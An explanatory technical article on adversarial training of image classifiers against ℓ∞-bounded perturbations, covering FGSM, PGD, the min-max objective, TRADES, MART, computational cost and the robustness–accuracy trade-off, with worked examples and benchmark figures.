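# Adversarial training against ℓ∞-bounded attacks: how it works, what it achieves and where it fails

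## Adversarial examples and the ℓ∞ limit

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. During training, an attack repeatedly alters the inputs by small amounts, chosen to cause as much error as possible, and the network must still learn the right answers. Researchers developed the method mainly for image recognition, after discovering in 2013 that they could make an accurate network misread any picture they tried by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

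The more an attacker may change an image, the easier the network is to fool. The most studied limit, called ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"), lets the attacker change every value in the image, but none by more than a fixed amount ε.

### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a row of numbers x that gives the intensity of each pixel in each colour channel, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is commonly used for testing. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so x contains 3,072 numbers. The network computes a score for each of the ten classes, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability.

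The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

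An attacker can run the same calculation on the image instead. With the weights held fixed, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the 3,072 input values form the input gradient, written ∇ₓL. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases, so the attacker can use the gradient to find changes that make an error more likely. The gradient takes little computation to obtain, using backpropagation, the same procedure used in training.

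### The ℓ∞ ball and the threat model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The definition needs a measure of "slightly", and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in wide use. The ℓ0 distance counts how many pixels changed, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value:

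‖x′ − x‖∞ = max(|x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′ₙ − xₙ|)

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x contains all inputs that differ from x by at most ε in every coordinate. Despite the name, it is a box with sides of length 2ε. Digital images usually store each value in steps of 1/255, so a limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. That allows up to roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ different images, too many to check one by one.

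An evaluation has to specify more than the limit on the change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a full threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In the standard ℓ∞ setting, any wrong label counts as success, and the attacker may move the input anywhere inside the ball. The attacker also knows everything about the network, including its weights (the "white-box" case). The white-box assumption comes from cryptography, where designers have long held that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

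The value of ε depends on the images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. These values are about 3% and 1.6% of the full range of intensity, and are meant to keep the true label the same everywhere in the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. A change of 0.3 is plainly visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. An attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Mądry and colleagues used this fact to show that an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 could not be a reliable measure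 of robustness.

### What such a change looks like

Papers in this field often describe the changes as imperceptible, which is about right for 1/255 but overstated for 8/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people what an altered bird photograph looks like, then showed them a mix of altered and unaltered ones. The participants spotted the altered photographs more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and more than half the time at 4/255, but did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255. A study of face photographs in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found a similar threshold, with people's error rate falling from 65% at 4/255 to 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255.

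Other attacks are harder to see at the same ε. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who knew to look for alterations flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Visibility evidently depends on the attack as well as on ε. The same paper compared four attacks at 16/255 by asking people to pick the 20 most altered images from a set of 40, and they picked 84% of one attack's images but only about 30% of another's.

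The standard limits do a better job of preserving what the picture shows. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) write in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people may detect the change, but the signal of the original class stays mostly intact. In their experiments, they showed people two altered versions of one image, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Even at ε = 2/255, people leaned slightly but reliably towards the version that networks also rated as more cat-like. These patterns therefore affect human vision, but far less than they affect a network.

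### Discovery, and why small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image, in ℓ2 distance, that would make the network output that label. They succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of photographs, a well-known ImageNet network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. On MNIST, a network still classified 51% of images correctly under noise that made the digits hardly readable, but 0% under adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the weakness was not specific to one network.

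Simpler classifiers failed in this way before deep networks did. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of an email could get it past a linear spam filter while keeping it readable.

A linear model also gives the simplest account of how a tiny change can have a large effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked it out as follows. Suppose a classifier computes one score, the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. Adding a change η to the image gives

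w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible while no entry of η exceeds ε in size. The best choice is to move every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score then shifts by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attack can raise the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Reversing the sign of every input change lowers the score by the same amount, so an image that scored 0.5 for "cat" drops to −0.46 and is no longer classified as a cat. No input changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise is much less effective because most of its contributions cancel. If the attacker chose each direction by coin toss, the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

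The effect is easy to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. The worst-case change at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. They extended the attack to deep networks by treating the loss as linear near the image, using the signs of the input gradient in place of the signs of the weights. This one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, also at ε = 0.25.

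Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that near-linear behaviour is the primary cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. That claim has held up less well. Many networks are built from linear pieces, and if the argument were right, an image and its FGSM version should fall within the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they fall in different pieces, with more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. Many small pushes in one direction still add up, but a deep network does not behave as a single linear function across the ball. Theorists are still studying the cause, as in the recent *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

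### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Its counterpart under attack is true worst-case accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network gives the right answer everywhere in the ball. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

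Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a named attack. It is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because the attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no change within the ball alters the correct answer. It is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a proof attempt may fail on an image that is safe.

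RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks with a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, lists one CIFAR-10 network for which both bounds are available at ε = 8/255. It is a small network whose makers trained it with proofs in mind. Its figures fall in this order (the line is not to scale):

```
0%         32.24%                    32.64%        44.73%         100%
|-------------|=========================|-------------|-------------|
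          certified   true value     robust         clean
```

The true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere in the double-ruled stretch. That stretch covers 40 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so this network's worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, but the network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs. The leaderboard lists no proven figure for its other 98 entries in this setting. The top entry has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but without a proof, its true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 73.71%.

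There is no such doubt for a network with ordinary training. The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% after the attack. Accuracy can't be lower than zero, so this upper bound is exact. Limits much smaller than 8/255 are enough to cause most of the loss of accuracy. Redgrave and Czajka measured a smaller standard network at several limits, and its accuracy fell from 91.67% on clean images to 39.15% at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and 0.04% at 4/255. At the two smallest limits, the people in their survey could seldom tell that an image had been altered.

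### Why researchers chose this limit, and what it leaves out

Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified the ℓ∞ ball by the precision of image files. A file with 8 bits per value already discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so they argued that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. This argument covers only the smallest limits, and the customary 8/255 is well beyond them. But even tiny changes can fool a network. Carlini and Wagner fooled one trained on ImageNet by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

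A more durable reason for using the ℓ∞ limit is that it is exact. Anyone can check whether an altered image lies inside the ball, so anyone can refute a claim of robustness with one counterexample. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a precise threat model, such claims are either untestable or trivially false.

The ℓ∞ ball is a poor model of real attackers, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued at length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person, but for most images it is a large change in ℓ∞ distance because every edge moves. Real attackers also seldom need to be subtle. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Malware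 authors can change their program however they like as long as it still works. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted whether a sign detector that resists tiny changes is worth having if it makes more mistakes on unaltered signs.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓ∞ model and similar models are "highly limited" and do not match real threats well. They argue that a network's failure under these models is still informative, even where its success is not, because a network that cannot withstand changes this small will almost certainly not withstand an attacker with more freedom. They also give a reason for the research that does not involve an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

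## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of training images, then updates the network's weights using the altered images and their original labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but their attack was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial training practical with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient per image. They gave clean and FGSM-altered MNIST digits equal weight in the loss, and the network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

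Random noise can't replace attacks in training, because a network can learn to handle noise and still be vulnerable to changes that all push its output in the same direction. The same researchers trained two networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the attack, and FGSM still made them misclassify 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss anywhere in its ε-ball. For N training images, the aim is then

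min over θ of (1/N) × Σᵢ max { L(θ, x′, yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε }

With the weights fixed, the attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the image in the ball with the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible. The statistician Abraham Wald was already working on problems of this form in 1939.

If the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.69 everywhere in a ball, the correct label has a probability above 50% throughout, which guarantees that no allowed change can alter the answer. But the inner maximum, like the true worst-case accuracy, is too hard to compute exactly, so training uses the highest-loss image that a fast attack can find.

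### One training iteration

FGSM takes a single step of the full size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The clip operation moves any value that has left the ball back to the nearest edge, and does the same for values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can hold. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps. One iteration of training with PGD runs as follows:

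1. Take a batch of training images and add a random offset between −ε and ε to every value, keeping the result between 0 and 1.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the input gradient at the altered images.
3. Move every value by α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip every value to the ball and to the valid range.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
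6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final altered images, update the weights, and discard the altered images.

Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST. They saw no benefit in several random starts per iteration, since each image gets a new start the next time it is used. Ten steps of 2/255 later became common for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used this setting in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with TRADES, a loss that balances clean and attacked images. So did *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which uses only two steps on ImageNet to save computation.

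A single pixel value shows what the clipping does. Take a bright one, 250/255, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. In units of 1/255, the ball allows anything from 242 to 258, but a valid image stops at 255. Suppose the random start adds 2, and the gradient is positive for three steps and negative for the other seven:

| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
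| Gradient sign | | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| After the move | 252 | 254 | 256 | 257 | 253 | 251 | 249 | 247 | 245 | 243 | 241 |
| After clipping | 252 | 254 | 255 | 255 | 253 | 251 | 249 | 247 | 245 | 243 | 242 |

The sign of the gradient can change partway because the effect of one value on the loss depends on the other 3,071, which are also changing. If the gradient at the unaltered image is also positive, FGSM sets this value to 255 in its single step, while PGD ends at the opposite edge. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, more than the full width of the ball, so every value can cross from one side to the other.

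### How close the attack comes to the worst case

PGD increases the loss until it reaches a local maximum, where no small move increases it further. The loss could be much higher elsewhere in the ball. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist.

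Small differences between loss peaks can still determine whether an image counts as robust. On one MNIST network, running a 40-step attack from 20 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

The loss on the image an attack finds cannot exceed the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) notes that the loss used in adversarial training is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Lowering this bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls. The training loss can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has stopped finding high-loss images, which is how single-step training sometimes fails.

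Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attack maximises a stand-in for classification error, so even the image with the highest loss in the ball may be classified correctly. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 40% on one image in the ball and spreads the rest evenly over the nine other classes. It classifies this image correctly, with a loss of 0.92. On another image in the ball, it gives the correct class 45% and a single wrong class 55%, so it misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image over the misclassified one.

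### Why training on the attacked image makes sense

The weight update treats the altered image as if it were an ordinary, fixed training example. But the worst image depends on the weights, and after the update a different one may take its place. Mądry and colleagues justified the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss in the ball around one image, and x* for the point where the loss reaches it. If x* is the only such point, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

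gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of L(θ, x*, y) with respect to θ, with x* held fixed

A small change in the weights can shift the worst image, x*, but the shift doesn't affect the loss to first order. If x* lies inside the ball, the loss is flat at that point. If x* lies at a corner, a small change in the weights will normally leave it there. The trainer can therefore find x*, hold it fixed, and compute the weight gradient in the usual way.

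Many real networks do not meet the conditions because they contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a group. Both create points where the loss is not differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argued that these points take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one.

Failing to find the true maximum is more serious. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is still the highest point of some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. That is true, but weaker than the original aim. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can give a useless update, and describes a case where the gradient is zero and training stops. However, *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that,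 under some further assumptions, training converges if the attack gets close enough to the maximum.

The argument also breaks down when two images tie for the worst. Mądry and colleagues had claimed that the update works at any maximum, tied or not. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. A small case shows how this can happen. Let a and b be changes to two weights, and let two images in the same ball have losses

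image A: 2 + a + b

image B: 2 + a − 2b

The losses on images A and B both start at 2. Training on A lowers a and b equally, say by 0.1 each. This reduces the loss on A to 1.8 but raises the loss on B to 2.1, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller learning rate would make the increase smaller but would not prevent it. Lowering only a would have reduced both losses. PGD finds many peaks of similar height, which suggests that near-ties are common, although exact ties may be rare.

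Latorre and colleagues designed an update that uses several maxima, and it raised robustness faster early in training. But plain PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a layer's values. The researchers say that current theory cannot explain why. The evidence for updating on the attacked image is therefore mainly experimental. In the runs that Mądry and colleagues reported, the loss under attack fell steadily throughout training.

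### The linear case

For a linear classifier, one FGSM step finds the exact worst case. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute the score w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is correct, and larger when the classifier is more confident in that correct prediction. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows, so the attacker maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

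As in the cat example, the attacker can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and will shift it away from the correct label. This gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For a linear model, adversarial training is ordinary training with ε times the sum of the absolute weights subtracted from every margin. Enlarging one weight by a small amount h subtracts another εh from every margin, so it helps only if it adds more than εh to the ordinary margin, averaged over the images that still affect the loss. Inputs only weakly related to the label therefore end up with zero weight, even if many of them together would have improved clean accuracy.

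Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived this result, compared it with L1 weight decay, a standard penalty that adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts the sum inside the loss, where its effect fades as the classifier becomes confident. In the cat example, the subtraction is 0.96. For the image with a margin of 0.5, this doubles the loss from 0.47 to 0.95. For an image with a margin of 5, it reduces the margin to 4.04 and raises the loss only from 0.007 to 0.018. Weight decay would add the same amount in both cases. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, while a weight decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on the training data.

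### What changes in a deep network

No such formula exists for a deep network, so researchers have to measure what adversarial training does. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took a trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it further on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the data. Afterwards, the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, was further from the images, and the loss surface around them was much less curved.

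Both slope and curvature help an attacker. Near an image, the loss after a change η is roughly

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g·η + ½ ηᵀHη

where g is the input gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. The slope term can add at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, just as in the linear case. The curvature term allows the loss to climb steeply a short distance away, even if the surface looks gentle at the image itself. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, and here a more linear network is the more robust one. The two findings are compatible if the harm comes from steepness: a linear surface with a gentle slope is safe.

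A smoother surface also makes simple attacks nearly as effective as elaborate ones. Before the extra training, the network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 but only 0.2% under PGD-20. Afterwards, it kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20. This helps during training because an attack with few steps is then nearly as strong as a longer one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely comes with it by training a network with a curvature penalty instead of attacks. At 8/255, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Low curvature therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the gain. The result also held up reasonably well under AutoAttack, a stronger test, with RobustBench listing a network from this work at 38.50%.

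The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was small enough for them to inspect its weights. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter acts as a brightness threshold, outputting zero for any pixel below some level β, so changing a pixel darker than β − ε by up to ε does not affect the output. This suits MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits. The researchers then tried building these features in by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

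### Network size and the 2017 results

A robust network has a harder job than an ordinary one, since its decision boundary has to go around whole boxes instead of single points. Mądry and colleagues found that size matters a great deal. Their smallest MNIST networks learned to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave up and predicted the same class for everything. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times wider, at ε = 8/255:

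| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Widening the PGD-trained network recovered 7.9 points of clean accuracy but added only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. MNIST was far easier, and the best network there had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, at ε = 0.3.

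Adversarial training may also be difficult because a few images with low confidence and large gradients dominate the weight updates, which can make the weights swing back and forth. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) derived this in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* by assuming that the attack hardly changes which ReLU units are active, so the result is only approximate. They also found that the sign step of an ℓ∞ attack reduces the imbalance, because it makes each move the same size regardless of the size of the gradient.

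The CIFAR-10 result of Mądry and colleagues has held up. RobustBench lists their network at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the robust accuracy reported in 2017. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write that adversarial training has consistently withstood attacks designed against it, and that the remaining problem is the computation it requires. The first claim fits the record, but the second is too generous, because the original network misclassifies more than half of the test images under attack.

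### What the extra steps cost

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate that training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, they measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven PGD steps, a factor of 6.9. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the image the previous one produced.

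The exact slowdown depends on the network and the hardware. For a small MNIST network, Johnson and Rim measured about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per pass through the training data, where K is the number of attack steps. With 40 steps, a pass took 110.5 seconds, about 20 times as long as in ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. Training their best model, which classifies photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. In 2019, one group used 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet.

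Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of the overhead by updating the weights and the image together, since one backward pass can produce the gradients for both. Their method trains on each batch several times in a row, so that the perturbation can develop over several steps, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, and the network reached 46.82% accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 45.84% of the seven-step network. Under AutoAttack, however, RobustBench lists 41.47% for their method, below the 44.04% for the original.

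General techniques for speeding up training also make adversarial training faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which allows fewer passes through the data. Seven-step training then took 68.8 minutes, compared with an earlier 4,966 minutes for a different network. It gave 50.69% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

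Johnson and Rim removed the input gradient altogether. Their method uses the network's weights and which units are active to find the directions in which the network is most sensitive, and it takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST, a network trained this way matched one given 40-step training against very small changes in ℓ2 distance. Against ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, it kept 70.05% accuracy, compared with 88.67% for the 40-step network, although neither was trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

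## Training losses and the trade-off with clean accuracy

The version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues made standard updates the network only on attacked images, and it lowers clean accuracy. Their wide CIFAR-10 network was about eight percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the same network after ordinary training. Later researchers changed the loss function to control this trade-off and disagreed about whether it is unavoidable.

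### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a network's failures under attack into two groups. Some images it gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an allowed change can flip the answer. No image belongs to both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

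RobustBench's figures for the network of Mądry and colleagues give a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of at least 43.10%, so most of its failures under attack were on images that it classified correctly without the attack.

Training can't lower these errors directly, because a count of mistakes changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so each error needs a smooth substitute. Cross-entropy works for the natural error. The substitute for the boundary error doesn't need the correct label. If a network is right on x and wrong on x′, its two predictions differ, so penalising that difference is enough.

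With two classes, the sign of a score f(x) can give the answer, so f(x)·f(x′) is negative when the answers on x and x′ differ. If φ is a decreasing loss that is at least 1 at zero, then φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 whenever the answers differ, for any positive λ. The largest value of this loss over x′ in the ball around x, averaged over all images, is therefore at least the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues combined this term with one for the natural error to get an upper bound on the robust error, and proved that no bound valid for every data distribution could be tighter. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of their inequality differed by less than 0.007.

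For more than two classes they had no such proof and extended the loss by analogy. The usual version measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

TRADES loss = −log p_y(x) + β × max { KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct label. The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The trainer chooses β, which equals 1/λ.

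TRADES also changes the attack, which now searches for the perturbed image whose prediction differs most from the clean image's, whatever the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so an attack starting there would never move. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise before taking the usual PGD steps. The second term doesn't involve the label, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

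### What a larger β does

Suppose a two-class network could classify a clean image and its altered version in either of two ways. Prediction A is confident and correct on the clean image but wrong on the altered one, where it gives the correct label only 45%. Prediction B barely favours the correct label on both images.

| | Correct label, clean | Correct label, altered | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
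|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 0.11 | 0.453 | 0.56 | 2.83 |
| B | 55% | 52% | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

At β = 1, the loss is slightly lower for A. At β = 6, it is much lower for B, which is robust on this image but has a small confidence margin. A network with margins this small on every image will misclassify some clean images.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β, at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and attacking it with 20 PGD steps:

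| β | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only one. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

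With a wide network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20. The earlier network from Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04%. TRADES was also more accurate under AutoAttack, where RobustBench lists 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for the earlier network.

### MART and a fairer comparison

TRADES uses the same β for every image. MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, varies it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020) introduced the method on the grounds that the images a network already gets wrong have an outsized effect on its final robustness. The loss is

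−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − largest wrong-label probability at x′) + λ × (1 − p_y(x)) × KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

The first term is the usual loss on the attacked image, and the second penalises the probability of the most likely wrong label. The third is the divergence from TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability that the network gives the correct label on the clean image. This weight is 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 0.8 when it is 20%, so the same divergence counts eight times as much in the second case.

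Published scores for these losses come from networks that differ in much besides the loss. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained all three methods in one code base, on the same small CIFAR-10 network, and averaged three runs:

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |

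The nine-point lead of TRADES shrinks to 0.9 points, and its clean accuracy is more than three points lower. Most of the original lead therefore probably came from other training choices, such as when to stop. MART does best against PGD-10, but it only matches plain PGD training against AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is five points lower. On a wider network, TRADES again leads the other two by about a point under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, MART with the wider network beats both other methods by about one point under AutoAttack.

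### The case that the conflict is unavoidable

All three losses give up clean accuracy for robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no loss could avoid this trade-off. Their example has one strongly predictive feature and many weakly predictive ones.

Every input is a cat or a dog, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but it has the wrong sign 5% of the time. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, so its sign is right only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, which puts the expected average three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

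An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can lower all the weak features of a cat by 0.06, so they centre on −0.03, like a dog's. The averaging classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature drops from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

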